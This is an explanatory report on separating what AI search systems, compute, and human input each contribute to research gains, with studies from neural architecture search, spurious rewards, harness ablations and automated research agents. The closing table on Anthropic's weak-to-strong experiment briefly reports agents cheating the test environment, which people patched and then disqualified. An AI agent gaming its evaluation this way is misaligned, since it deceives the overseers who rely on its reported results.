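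Oved and colleagues acknowledge that this flattening also puts evolution at a disadvantage. They could compare the two sides only until the 8,000 samples ran out, so the comparison covers about a fifth of the evolutionary runs' logged data. The evolutionary scores were still rising then, so the leads are lower bounds. An average set of 40 runs used 194 million tokens, which would take nearly 39,000 samples of 5,000 tokens each to match.

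The results also depend on the model. With Claude Haiku 4.5 on the two mathematical tasks, the leads at equal tokens were similar, at 1 to 7% for circle packing and 17 to 26% for Heilbronn. With Gemini 2.5 Flash on the three other tasks, evolution did much better, leading by 30% on average and by 53 to 59% on Cloudcast, where it had barely beaten sampling with GPT-5 mini. All three are small models that newer ones have surpassed, so these percentages are a poor guide to what evolution would add today. The same comparison can be made with any model, and the Heilbronn and Gemini results show that it can confirm an advantage as well as remove one.

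### Which unit to use

Tokens are a good unit when both sides use the same model and scoring takes little compute. Token counts are already in the logs, and they don't change when a provider changes its prices. Counting model calls is not an adequate substitute, because late calls in an evolutionary run have much longer prompts than early ones. When Oved and colleagues gave both sides the same number of calls, the average lead was almost the same as when both sides had the same number of proposals.

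But providers usually charge more for tokens the model writes than for tokens it reads, and a proposal is long mostly because it gives the model more to read. Suppose a proposal uses 19,000 tokens read and 4,000 written, a sample uses 1,000 read and 4,000 written, and a written token costs eight times as much as a read one. The proposal then uses 4.6 times as many tokens as the sample but costs only about 1.5 times as much. Oved and colleagues suggest that readers can convert their token counts to costs by multiplying by the current rate, but readers need separate counts for tokens read and tokens written to do this.

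Token counts also omit the compute used for scoring. A researcher who draws five times as many samples has to run the scorer five times as often, which adds little compute if each run takes a second but a great deal if it trains a network. If scoring a candidate uses the same compute as generating 100,000 tokens, then generating and scoring a 23,000-token proposal takes only 17% more compute than doing the same for a 5,000-token sample. In that case, it is nearly fair to compare the two methods at equal numbers of candidates.

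Dollars are the natural unit for judging whether a search was worth it, because they can combine tokens, chips and salaries in one figure. But prices depend on the date and the contract. Strubell and colleagues give a price range of $44,055 to $146,848 for the same number of TPU hours. Accelerator-hours vary less, but the paper has to name the chip, because chips differ in speed. Patterson and colleagues found that a TPU v2 trains the large Transformer 4.3 times as fast as a P100.

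Wall-clock time measures how long a company waits for a result, but not how many machines were running. NASNet's search took four days on 500 GPUs. Comparing methods by elapsed time also favours independent sampling, because all the samples can run at once, while each round of an evolutionary search can't start until earlier candidates have been scored.

The practical solution is to publish the raw quantities: tokens read and written by each model, hours used on each type of chip, and elapsed time. Anyone can then convert them into the unit that suits the question.

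### When each generation gets more compute

A newer generation of an AI system has usually been trained with more compute than the one before it, and may use more for each answer. Its higher score then mixes the effects of better methods and more compute. Zoph and Le's image classifier was an early example, since part of its improvement came from making the network larger.

The cleanest test trains both methods at both budgets. Suppose that an old system scores 60 and its successor, trained with four times the compute, scores 70. The developers then run the two missing combinations:

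| | Old budget | New budget |
|---|---|---|
| Old method | 60 | 68 |
| New method | 62 | 70 |

In this invented example, the extra compute accounts for eight of the ten points and the new method for two, so if an AI designed the method, only those two points can be credited to the AI.

A laboratory is unlikely to pay for the two extra runs at the largest model sizes. Instead, it can train small models with each method and estimate how much compute the old method would need to match the new one. But an advantage at small sizes may not hold at larger ones, as the dispute over the optimizer Muon illustrates.

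The choice of unit affects whether the AI gets credit for an improvement. If an AI rewrites the training code so that the same chips process twice as much text per hour, the next model can train on twice as much text in the same time. Comparing the models at equal amounts of text would hide this improvement, while comparing them at equal accelerator-hours would show it. If the company instead doubled the text by buying more chips, the AI had no part in it, and the accelerator-hours comparison would correctly give it no credit.

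The searches need the same check, because if each generation of an improver gets a larger search budget, better results don't show that it has become a better improver. Primer's search passes this check because it used 16% less compute than the Evolved Transformer search, on the same type of chip, and found a much faster design. However, people made that progress, since they designed both searches.

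## Finding which part of the system produced the gain

Two systems with the same budget can still differ in several ways. A new architecture search method may come with a new search space, a better training recipe and a new rule for choosing candidates, and its final score reflects all of them. In a language-model system, the score also depends on the model that proposes the changes. If a company switches to a newer model, rewrites the harness and changes the prompt in the same month, any of the three could explain a higher score.

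An ablation measures how much a component contributes by removing it, or replacing it with something simpler, and running the system again. Lindauer and Hutter recommend doing this for every component that changed, especially those outside the search method. They also recommend two random baselines. Random search draws many candidates at random and keeps the best. Random sampling draws a single candidate and returns it, so its expected score is the average of the search space. Suppose random sampling scores 94%, random search 95% and a new method 95.2%, all with the same training recipe. The search space and recipe would then account for the 94%, picking the best of many candidates would add one point, and the new method's way of choosing candidates would add 0.2 points.

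### Testing two changes together

Suppose a team introduces a new search space and a new search method, and accuracy rises from 90% to 96%. In this invented example, the team runs all four combinations:

| | Old search method | New search method |
|---|---|---|
| Old search space | 90% | 91% |
| New search space | 92% | 96% |

The new method adds one point in the old space and four in the new one. The difference between those two effects is called the interaction:

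$$(96-92)-(91-90)=3.$$

The new search space alone adds two of the six points, the new search method alone adds one, and the other three appear only when the team uses both. It would be wrong to credit those three points to either one alone.

A typical ablation starts from the finished system and removes one part at a time. Here, accuracy falls by four points without the new method and by five without the new space. These losses total nine points, more than the whole gain, because each includes the three points of interaction. The team can't detect this double counting from these two runs alone, because the runs would have had the same scores if the old combination had scored 87% and there had been no interaction. The team therefore also has to run the version with both parts removed, under the same conditions. A published score for the old system can't replace that run if it came from a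 different training recipe.

Removing one part at a time can also make useful parts look useless. If either of two changes alone raises accuracy from 90% to 95%, and both together also give 95%, then removing just one makes no difference, but removing both lowers accuracy to 90%. This can happen when two parts fix the same problem, for example when a stronger language model avoids coding errors that a new harness would have caught.

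Running every combination is called a factorial design, and the number of runs doubles with each added part. Five parts have 32 combinations, whereas removing them one at a time takes only six runs, including the full system. A sensible compromise is to run every combination of the two or three parts most likely to depend on each other and remove the rest one at a time. Measuring an interaction as precisely as a difference between two scores also takes twice as many runs of each combination, because the estimate combines the noise of four scores instead of two.

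### How little the search added to an average network

Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, separated the search method from the space and the recipe for eight architecture searches on five image datasets. For each search, they drew eight random architectures from its own search space and ran the search itself eight times. They then trained all sixteen networks with that method's own recipe and calculated the relative improvement

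$$RI=100\times\frac{Acc_m-Acc_r}{Acc_r},$$

where $Acc_m$ is the average accuracy of the architectures the method found and $Acc_r$ is that of the random ones. A good space or recipe raises both averages, so it does not count in the method's favour.

These are the results, in percent, for four of the eight methods. P-DARTS is a variant of DARTS, and NAO trains a network to predict which architectures will do well.

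| Dataset | DARTS | P-DARTS | ENAS | NAO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.44 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 0.23 | 1.20 | −3.44 | −0.01 |
| Sport8 (sports) | −0.13 | 0.51 | 0.67 | −2.05 |
| MIT67 (indoor scenes) | 0.10 | 1.19 | 0.13 | −1.53 |
| Flowers102 (flowers) | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.47 | −0.13 |

Across all eight methods, 27 of the 40 results were above zero, but only seven exceeded 1%. P-DARTS was the only method that beat the average architecture on every dataset. Seven of the eight methods did at least as well as random on CIFAR-10. Results on the other datasets were more erratic, possibly because the methods' developers had tuned them on CIFAR-10.

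The training recipe affected accuracy much more than the search did. Yang and colleagues trained eight random architectures from the DARTS space with ten recipes. The most elaborate recipe added cutout and other automatic image distortions, switched off random paths during training, widened the network and trained it for 1,500 epochs instead of 600. Networks trained this way were over three percentage points more accurate than those trained with the plainest recipe, while the best search had gained 0.69 points over random architectures on the same dataset. One of the eight random networks reached 98.15%, 0.25 points below the record at the time. The recipes had a similar effect on ResNet-50, a human-designed network. Part of the elaborate recipe's gain comes from extra compute, since it trains a wider network for longer.

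A search may improve only slightly on the average architecture either because the search is weak or because no architecture in the space is much better than average. Yang and colleagues fully trained 214 random architectures from the DARTS space. Their accuracies averaged 97.03% and ranged from 96.18% to 97.56%, so even the best was only about half a point above the average. DARTS's 0.32% improvement on CIFAR-10 is about 0.3 points, more than half of that gap. This suggests that DARTS does find better architectures, but that people had already removed most of the bad options from the space. When Yang and colleagues replaced the usual operations with a deliberately poor set, the accuracy distribution shifted by only 0.18 points, so they attribute the accuracy to the hand-designed structure around the operations.

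### Networks with random wiring

Xie, Kirillov and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Randomly Wired Neural Networks for Image Recognition*, went further and left out the search. They wrote programs called generators that connect a network's nodes at random, using three standard methods from graph theory. The most successful generator starts with 32 nodes in a ring, each linked to its nearest neighbours, then redirects many of the links to random nodes. Every node performs the same operation.

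On ImageNet, five networks from this generator averaged 74.7% accuracy, ranging from 74.4% to 75.0%. Among searched networks of similar size, the best version of NASNet had 74.0%, DARTS 73.1% and the best version of AmoebaNet 75.7%. These results are good evidence that a network can reach this level of accuracy without a search. The lead over NASNet is weak evidence that random wiring is better, because Xie and colleagues matched the length of training to that of the earlier papers but other training details may differ.

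The choice of generator mattered far more than which random network it produced. Networks from one generator typically varied with a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.4 points, but the average accuracy of different generators ranged from 70.7% to 73.8% in a shorter training run. People had chosen the generators and tried out values for their one or two settings. The result therefore still depends on human design despite the random wiring, and crediting the gain to chance would be as misleading as crediting it to a search algorithm.

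### Good search methods with bad scores

A search method can also fail because its evaluation method gives misleading results. *Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search* (Yu, Sciuto and colleagues, 2019) compared ten runs each of ENAS, DARTS and NAO with random architectures trained in the same way. On Penn Treebank, none of the three was significantly better than random, and NAO was worse. On CIFAR-10, the random architectures averaged 96.44%, against 96.62% for DARTS, 96.79% for ENAS and 96.86% for NAO. The paper describes these results as similar to random, but by its own statistical test the small leads of ENAS and NAO are unlikely to be due to chance.

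They suspected weight sharing, which all three methods use to score candidates with little compute. To test this, they compared the ranking that shared weights gave with the true ranking from training each architecture separately. The usual measure of agreement is Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.

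For a search space of 32 recurrent cells, tau averaged −0.004 over ten runs, so the shared weights gave no indication of which cell was better. For the image networks of NAS-Bench-101, tau averaged 0.195, which means the shared weights ordered about 60% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. *Deeper Insights into Weight Sharing in Neural Architecture Search* (2020) reports somewhat better agreement, but in one run tau swung between 0.1 and 0.7 over the last ten epochs, so the winner depended on when the search stopped. *SGAS* (2019) reports tau values of 0.16 and −0.29 for two versions of DARTS.

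Yu and colleagues then replaced the shared-weight scores with the true accuracies from the NAS-Bench-101 table and kept the rest of ENAS unchanged. With shared weights, the best architecture from ten ENAS searches ranked 96,939th out of about 423,000, and the best of ten random draws would beat it 93% of the time. With true accuracies, the best architecture ranked 4,610th, and the best of ten random draws would beat it about 10% of the time.

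The average accuracies show a real interaction:

| | Shared-weight scores | True accuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Average architecture in the space | 90.93% | 90.93% |
| Architecture chosen by ENAS | 91.83% | 93.54% |

The controller added 0.9 points with the poor scores from shared weights and 2.6 points with true accuracies. An ablation that replaced the controller with random choice only under weight sharing would have made the controller look almost useless. This experiment could use true accuracies without further training because Ying and colleagues had already trained every network. In an ordinary search, obtaining them would require the enormous amount of computation that weight sharing was meant to avoid. Weight sharing does not always fail, since TuNAS used it and clearly beat random search on ImageNet.

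DARTS has a more specific weakness. Zela, Elsken and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding and Robustifying Differentiable Architecture Search*, ran it on simplified versions of its own search space, which should have been easier to search. DARTS filled the cells with skip connections, which pass their input on unchanged and have no weights to train. In one version, DARTS could choose only between a convolution (a learned filter) and an operation that replaced its input with random noise, and it chose the noise for five of the eight connections.

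The table gives the test error on CIFAR-10, where lower is better:

| Operations available | Random search with weight sharing | DARTS | DARTS, more strongly regularized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two pre-selected for each connection | 3.23% | 3.84% | 2.78% |
| Convolution or skip | 3.66% | 4.85% | 3.31% |
| Convolution, skip or nothing | 2.95% | 3.34% | 2.51% |
| Convolution or noise | 8.07% | 7.20% | 3.56% |

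The validation error kept falling while the chosen architectures got worse, so the optimization itself was working. Zela and colleagues trace the problem to the last step, when DARTS replaces its weighted mixture of operations with only the strongest ones. If the validation loss rises steeply around the best mixture, this replacement greatly worsens performance. They measured the steepness by the largest eigenvalue of $\nabla^2_\alpha L_{val}$, the matrix of second derivatives of the validation loss with respect to the mixing weights. In one search space, this eigenvalue had a correlation of 0.87 with test error across 24 architectures.

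*DARTS-* (Chu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) offers another explanation: skip connections have an unfair advantage over the other operations. The method adds an auxiliary skip connection during the search so that the operations compete on more equal terms. *Noisy Differentiable Architecture Search* (2020) also found good architectures in searches where the curvature kept growing, so high curvature is a warning sign but doesn't always mean a bad result.

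Whatever the full explanation, the fix shows that the search method was worth keeping. Zela and colleagues ran DARTS with four strengths of regularization, a penalty on large network weights during the search, and picked the best result on validation data. Across twelve combinations of search space and dataset, plain DARTS beat random search with weight sharing in three, and regularized DARTS beat random search in eight. On the original space with CIFAR-10, where DARTS's developers had tuned it, regularization made no real difference (2.95% error against 2.91%). On CIFAR-100 it cut the error from 20.6% to 18.0%. Someone who had tested only on CIFAR-10 would have concluded that the extra regularization was unnecessary.

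### Training on random rewards

Reinforcement learning for language models also has parts that researchers can replace one by one. The model writes several answers to each problem, a reward marks the good ones, and an update rule makes those answers more likely. To test whether improvement depends on correct rewards, Shao and colleagues replaced them with random ones in *Spurious Rewards* (2025). According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this kind of training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B still gained 21.4 points on the MATH-500 problems, compared with 29.1 points from correct rewards.

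If the reported scores are taken at face value, about three quarters of the gain did not depend on whether the answers were right. Both gains shrink with the higher starting score that Hochlehnert and colleagues measured, but the difference of nearly 8 points between the two trained models doesn't depend on the starting score. That difference is therefore the best estimate of what the correct rewards contributed.

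The effect did not carry over to Llama or OLMo2 models, which improved little with random rewards or got worse. Even Qwen's gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer competition.

Shao and colleagues point to clipping, a part of the update rule that limits how much one step can change a token's probability. If the limit is 20%, a token with a probability of 0.9 can rise to 1, while one with a probability of 0.02 can rise only to 0.024. Random rewards should not favour any behaviour on average, but clipping can make the updates favour what the model already tends to do. Qwen's mathematics models tend to reason in a style resembling computer code, which helps them on MATH-500.

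*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that Qwen had seen the test problems before. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest for 54.6% of the problems, while Llama-3.1-8B did so for only 3.8%. On a new benchmark that Qwen could not have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports this account by identifying network layers that seem to switch the model from reasoning to recall. However, the paper counts a problem as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, so it partly assumes the explanation it sets out to test.

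*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes both accounts. It argues that the clipping effect is too weak to teach the model anything and clipping mainly makes the model's answers less varied. It also found gains from random rewards in a strong model outside the Qwen family, where contamination is a less obvious explanation. The studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings, so they don't settle the question.

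Random rewards are a useful control. If a model improves after training on its own judgements, researchers should repeat the training with those judgements shuffled at random. If the gain stays the same, the content of the judgements did not produce it. Researchers should also repeat the experiment with a model from another family, and use a test released after both models.

### Which parts of a harness help

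Systems for evolutionary search with a language model combine many design choices, and their developers usually test these choices together. In *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*, Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026) examined the design choices separately in OpenEvolve and in TTT-Discover's search component, which explores a tree of programs.

Their starting point was a simple loop in which the language model writes several variants of the best program so far, the scorer grades them, and the best one becomes the next starting point. They then added the parts of OpenEvolve step by step:

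1. an archive of several top programs to build on, in place of only the best
2. occasional returns to a random earlier program
3. more rounds with fewer variants in each
4. extra programs in the prompt as inspiration, chosen for variety
5. several separate populations that sometimes exchange programs.

They built up the tree search in the same way. In total, they tested 30 harnesses on twelve combinations of model and problem, using four open-weight models of 3 to 120 billion parameters and three mathematical problems. They ran each harness five times per combination, and the simple loop 30 or 100 times to show how much its results varied by luck.

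A larger archive did not significantly improve scores in any combination. Returning to random earlier programs helped both of the larger models on the Heilbronn triangle problem but lowered scores in other combinations. The full OpenEvolve harness usually did worse than simpler versions of itself. Gupta and colleagues estimated the chance that each harness's best of five runs would beat the simple loop's best of five on at least seven of the twelve combinations. The estimate was 91% for the simple loop when it returned to a random earlier program on 20% of rounds, and 3% for full OpenEvolve.

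Even the 91% is not firm evidence. It looked significant on its own (p = 0.023), but not after correcting for the number of harnesses tested (p = 0.68). No harness was reliably better than the simple loop overall.

The comparison matched the harnesses on the number of programs generated but not on tokens. This probably favoured OpenEvolve, whose prompts contain extra programs, so a lack of compute doesn't explain its poor results. But each run generated at most 1,600 programs, and separate populations may need longer runs to help. Stronger models could also change the ranking, since the harness's effect depended on the model in this study.

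Gupta and colleagues suggest choosing the harness separately for each problem. In their best version, twelve runs with randomly chosen harnesses start together, and the weakest are stopped a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through, leaving one. This version scored 85.8% on average, against 84.4% for five complete runs of the simple loop at the same budget. As a control, they also ran five randomly chosen harnesses to the end, which scored 84.5%, so nearly all of the improvement came from stopping weak runs early and very little from varying the harness. However, about 60% of the average gain over the simple loop comes from one combination, the smallest model on the Heilbronn problem.

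### Do agents design algorithms or tune settings?

An agent that can edit anything may still spend its time on settings that an ordinary tuner could handle. In *AI4AI-Bench*, Chi, Li and colleagues (2026) checked what agents changed. They gave each agent four hours with one of ten research codebases and asked it to improve the training algorithm. The tasks included fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and removing unneeded weights from a model. They then ran the edited code from scratch for up to twelve hours and scored the result with an evaluator the agent could not access.

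On their scale, 0.1 is the score of the original algorithm and 1 is the best score possible. Six models, five of them at several levels of reasoning effort, averaged 0.166. Claude Opus 5 did best with 0.250. In 124 of 290 attempts, the result was worse than the original algorithm.

A language model then sorted the edits from 263 submissions. In 141 of them, the agent had changed only how the run was carried out, such as its length, its learning rate or which saved version of the model to keep. In the other 122, it had changed how the model learns, such as the loss, the update rule or the training data. This second group averaged 0.226, compared with 0.126 for the first. Agents with more reasoning effort changed how the model learns more often, in 64% of submissions at the highest level and 8% at the lowest.

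Chi and colleagues' comparison can't establish their conclusion that changing the algorithm produces the gains, because the agents chose what to change and the stronger models more often chose the algorithm. Almost half of the gap also comes from one task, a puzzle on which several agents replaced reinforcement learning with imitation of perfect moves. Without that task, the averages are 0.182 and 0.128. Imitation learning was a good choice of algorithm for the puzzle, but it is a well-known technique.

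Nearly every agent also changed the length of training, including those that changed the algorithm. An ablation could separate the effects of the settings and the algorithm by running four versions of the code for each successful submission: the original, one with only the new settings, one with only the new algorithm, and one with both. If the new settings alone produce most of the gain, the agent was mainly tuning. Running a standard tuner on the original code would show whether that tuning needed a language model.

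### Carrying out an ablation

A test that removes one part of the system can overstate how much that part contributed. The other settings were chosen with the part in place, so they need some retuning after it is removed, with the same effort for every version. The remaining parts should also get the compute it used. If a harness uses a third of its tokens on an agent that reviews the code, the version without the reviewer should get those tokens for extra proposals.

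Replacing a part is often more informative than deleting it. Deleting the reward would stop training, whereas making it random lets training continue and removes only the information it carries. Similarly, researchers can test a system that learns from its past experiments by replacing its records with equally long ones from an unrelated task and seeing whether it does worse.

The most important factors to vary independently when testing a claim of self-improvement are the improver and everything around it. A laboratory could run the old and new models in both the old and new harnesses, on the same problem and with the same scorer. If the new model does no better than the old one in either harness, the gain came from the harness. To test whether the system also became better at improving itself, the laboratory would need a frozen-improver control, in which the original model makes every change.

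The prompt and the problem description also belong on the list of parts. Gupta and colleagues cite work in which simple baselines matched elaborate evolutionary systems and performance depended mainly on the search space and the prompt, both of which people usually write.

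## Counting what people supplied

The prompt and the problem description are only two of the things that people contribute to a search. Human input means anything people supplied for a run, from the choice of problem to the selection of the result. A ledger with four parts is a practical way to record it:

- Before the run, people choose the problem, search space, starting program, scorer and budget, and they may put hints in the prompt.
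- During the run, they restart crashed jobs, repair code or steer the search towards certain ideas.
- After the run, they choose which result to report and clean it up.
- The inherited part is what people had already produced for other purposes, such as the text and code that a language model trained on and the research papers it can look up.

Some human contributions are easy to miss because the step was partly automatic. Ferreira and colleagues, for example, extracted the 14 hyperparameters of Karpathy's script automatically but set their ranges by hand, so the ranges should be counted as human input.

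As agents take over the coding, more of the human work moves to the first part. *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) describes people specifying the task, its evaluators and the standards for each stage. The second part rarely disappears. In *Autonomous Research for Open-Ended Problems* (2026), a case study on retrieving telecom support tickets, the agents needed "babysitting". They also started from documentation, data, code, an evaluation pipeline and baselines that people had built, so the paper does not treat its comparison between agents and a human researcher as controlled.

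### Autonomy and dependence

People often confuse whether a system needed a person while it ran with how much of its gain would disappear without what people supplied.

How much people intervene in a search can be very different from how many of the ideas they supply. In the NASNet search, the controller chose every cell, but people supplied the network's overall layout and the set of possible operations. A search that needs someone to restart it whenever a job crashes is not fully autonomous, but the restart adds no ideas and a short script could do it. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) proposes six levels of scientific autonomy and points out that they describe human intervention, not scientific merit.

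Answering the second question requires an ablation that removes something a person supplied. *ASI-Bench* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) did this for 60 research tasks in 11 fields. Each task came in several versions with the same goal, data and scoring. One version gave the agent a complete procedure, another gave only the method, such as a type of equation and a suitable way to solve it, and a third gave neither.

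| What people supplied | Average of 18 systems | GPT-5.6 Sol, highest effort | Claude Opus 5 (one run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full procedure | 50.9 | 71.8 | 72.3 |
| Method only | 29.1 | 49.6 | 45.8 |
| Neither | 26.6 | 51.6 | 40.7 |

The agents did the work themselves in all three versions, but without the human guidance they lost almost half of their score on average. Nearly all of the loss came from removing the step-by-step procedure. Naming the method added only 2.5 points on average, and GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well when it chose its own. Part of the drop may come from the scoring, since an agent that follows its own method may be less likely to match the experts' reference results.

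Autonomy also varies within a single project. *ZGCM-1* (2026), which describes a mathematics and search model, reports how nine contributors rated the AI's autonomy on 11 kinds of work, using a five-level scale. The AI reached level 4 in running experiments and in deployment, meaning that it planned and carried out work within goals that people set. In designing the architecture and the learning algorithm, it was typically at level 2 and never above 3. These ratings are the developers' own impressions, but a rating for each task is more useful than one overall figure, such as the share of code that an AI wrote.

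### Credit for inherited knowledge

A language model's training on human writing does not make a run less autonomous, just as a mathematician who solves a problem alone using textbooks has still solved it alone. But that training does limit how much of the result we can credit to new discovery. If the key idea was already in the literature, the system may deserve credit for finding it, adapting it and making it work, but not for inventing it.

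A test in mathematics shows how large the difference can be. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, ran Google DeepMind's agent Aletheia on 700 problems that a database of Paul Erdős's conjectures listed as open. Mathematicians could grade 200 of its proposed solutions, and judged 63 technically correct under some reading of the problem and 13 correct under the intended one. According to *Agent Solves Stubborn Math Problems*, a news report on the work, someone had already solved nine of those 13 problems. One of the nine, posed in 1980, was nearly identical to a problem from a 2012 selection test for China's mathematical olympiad team.

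Feng and colleagues therefore rate autonomy and mathematical significance on separate scales. They classify several of the Erdős solutions as essentially autonomous but of negligible novelty. Both descriptions are accurate, but a headline that mentions only the autonomy would mislead readers.

One objection is that human researchers inherit nearly everything too. They do, so human and AI results should both be judged by what they add to the published record. A new combination of old techniques can pass this test. Applying it requires searching the literature for the winning idea and comparing the result with the best published method, not just with the starting program.

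The distinction also matters for forecasting. A laboratory can make real progress by having an AI apply published tricks that its staff had not yet used. But the supply of unused tricks is limited, so fast early gains of this kind are weak evidence that later gains will come as fast.

### From hand-designed cells to AutoML-Zero

In architecture search, the most important human input usually came before the run. For NASNet, people designed the overall layout and picked the operations the search could choose from. Such hand-designed structure probably also explains why random networks from the DARTS search space did almost as well as searched ones.

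Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) argued in *AutoML-Zero* that hand-designed building blocks bias a search towards algorithms people already know, so they tried to remove those blocks. Their search assembled whole learning algorithms from 65 operations of the kind students learn by the end of high school, such as multiplying a vector by a number. The operations included no network layers or derivatives.

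Each candidate was a program with three functions. Setup prepared the memory, Predict turned an example into a prediction, and Learn changed the memory after the program received the right answer. In the main experiment, all three functions started empty. An evolutionary rule repeatedly copied the best of a few randomly chosen programs, made a random change to the copy, such as inserting an instruction, and then discarded the oldest program.

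The search tasks were small, such as distinguishing two classes of CIFAR-10 pictures using compressed versions of them. In 13 of 20 searches, the resulting algorithm beat a hand-designed two-layer neural network on pairs of classes not used in the search. Real and colleagues then tested the best algorithm on uncompressed pictures. It classified 84.06% of the test pictures correctly, compared with 82.22% for the hand-designed network, which they had tuned with as much compute as they spent on finding and tuning the evolved algorithm. The evolved algorithm was also more accurate on three other image datasets.

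The choice of search method mattered much more without the human building blocks. Only about one random program in ten million was good enough at fitting even a straight-line relationship. Evolution was five times as efficient as random search on that task, and random search found no good enough programs for nonlinear data.

People still chose the tasks, the list of operations, the frame of three functions and a fixed loop that feeds in one example at a time. This loop rules out techniques that work on batches of examples. After the run, they had to repair some of the evolved programs. A program might, for instance, compute its learning rate from an expression that happened to give a good value on the search tasks but would not on others. The researchers found such lines by hand and replaced them with constants they could tune, work they describe as time-consuming. They also tidied the winning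 code for publication, without changing its performance.

The paper's best-known result, the rediscovery of backpropagation (the standard way to train a neural network), needed more human input. The researchers limited the search to operations that a two-layer network uses, set each function to the length of a known solution, and generated the data with networks of the same kind. They acknowledge that these choices favour known algorithms, and they removed them for the main experiment.

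The search took almost nothing from the literature, because its edits were random. The winning program normalized its gradients and accumulated its weights over time, both close to known techniques. A language model might have recalled these from its training data, but this search had to find them, so the rediscovery is good evidence that the search works. Working without that prior knowledge required a run on about 10,000 processes and produced an algorithm that could not use convolutions, the standard operation for image recognition.

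### Simple baselines with the same prompt

A few lines of a prompt can contain a lot of human input. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) examined how much this affects evolutionary search by comparing ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, with two simple baselines.

The first baseline is independent sampling. The second is sequential conditioned sampling. The language model writes 20 programs, then writes 20 more, with each prompt including three working programs picked at random from the previous batch, regardless of score. After ten batches, the process starts over.

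They tested all three methods on nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve paper. For each problem, the language model writes a program that outputs a list of numbers, and a checker turns the list into a mathematical bound. In circle packing, for example, the numbers are the positions and sizes of 26 circles inside a square, and the goal is to maximize the sum of their radii. Every method got the same prompt with minimal hints, used models from the Gemini 2.5 family, and had a budget of $20 per problem.

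| Problem (better direction) | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower) | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher) | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Uncertainty inequality (lower) | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős minimum overlap (lower) | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
| Sums and differences of sets (higher) | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
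| Ratio of largest to smallest distance (lower) | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 |
| Heilbronn triangles (higher) | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions (higher) | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Circle packing (higher) | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

Sequential sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, tied on two and lost on three. Independent sampling won on two, tied on two and lost on five. Since Gideoni and colleagues could run ShinkaEvolve only once per problem, the fair conclusion is that sequential sampling and ShinkaEvolve did about equally well. The researchers took care to run ShinkaEvolve well, tuning some of its settings, which were uncompetitive at first, and getting help with the runs from its lead developer.

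Both baselines also beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten optimization contests when each method wrote 50 programs. Sequential sampling beat AIDE, a system designed for machine-learning competitions, in six of ten such competitions, while independent sampling beat it in only two.

ShinkaEvolve comes with an expert prompt for circle packing. The prompt includes the best known sum of radii, advice to put larger circles in the middle and smaller ones at the edges, and the name of a software package that can optimize the sizes. ShinkaEvolve reached its published result in all three runs with this prompt and in one of three with the minimal prompt. With so few runs, a split this favourable to the expert prompt would occur by chance one time in five even if the choice of prompt had no effect.

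The same hints made the baselines worse. Independent sampling fell from 2.632 to 2.626 and sequential sampling from 2.636 to 2.621. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that ShinkaEvolve's developers wrote the prompt to correct mistakes their own system tended to make. But independent sampling matched ShinkaEvolve's best result within 1,000 samples when its prompt included a function for computing the largest possible radii exactly.

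The biggest change came from restating the uncertainty inequality problem, which concerns how close to zero a function and its Fourier transform can both stop being negative. AlphaEvolve had lowered the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521 by adjusting the coefficients of a formula that mathematicians had devised, and all three methods in the table stopped at the same value. Gideoni and colleagues then allowed the formula eight terms instead of four and rescaled it to avoid numerical errors. All three methods then reached 0.3482, again for $20. The human reformulation lowered the bound by 0.0039, compared with 0.0002 for AlphaEvolve's search.

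The search method can still matter. On the kissing-number problem, all three methods stayed far below AlphaEvolve's 593, so something other than the formulation was holding them back. But when several methods stop at the same value, the limit probably comes from how people formulated the problem. An agent that changed the formulation itself would deserve the credit for that, but in these systems people kept it fixed.

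### Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment

In April 2026, Anthropic published a study comparing AI agents with people on an open research problem. The problem is how to train a strong model when its only teacher is a weaker one, and it stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) summarizes the work, and *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, gives the details.

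The score is the share of the performance gap that a method recovers:

$$\frac{\text{student}-\text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{teacher}}.$$

The ceiling is the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. With a teacher at 60% accuracy, a student at 75% and a ceiling of 80%, the method has recovered three-quarters of the gap between the teacher and the ceiling.

Two researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered 0.23 on a dataset of people's preferences between pairs of chat replies. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 0.97 within five days. Their 800 total hours of work cost about $18,000. The agents proposed methods, ran the experiments and shared their findings without a prescribed workflow.

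| Part of the ledger | What people supplied |
|---|---|
| Before | The problem and the score; both models; three datasets with known shortcuts removed; working code for the older methods; a vague starting direction for each agent; tools for sharing results |
| During | Patches to the test environment as agents found ways to cheat |
| After | Inspection and disqualification of entries that cheated; choice of the methods to test further |
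| Inherited | The research that posed the problem; the published techniques that the agents combined; the training data of Claude and both smaller models |

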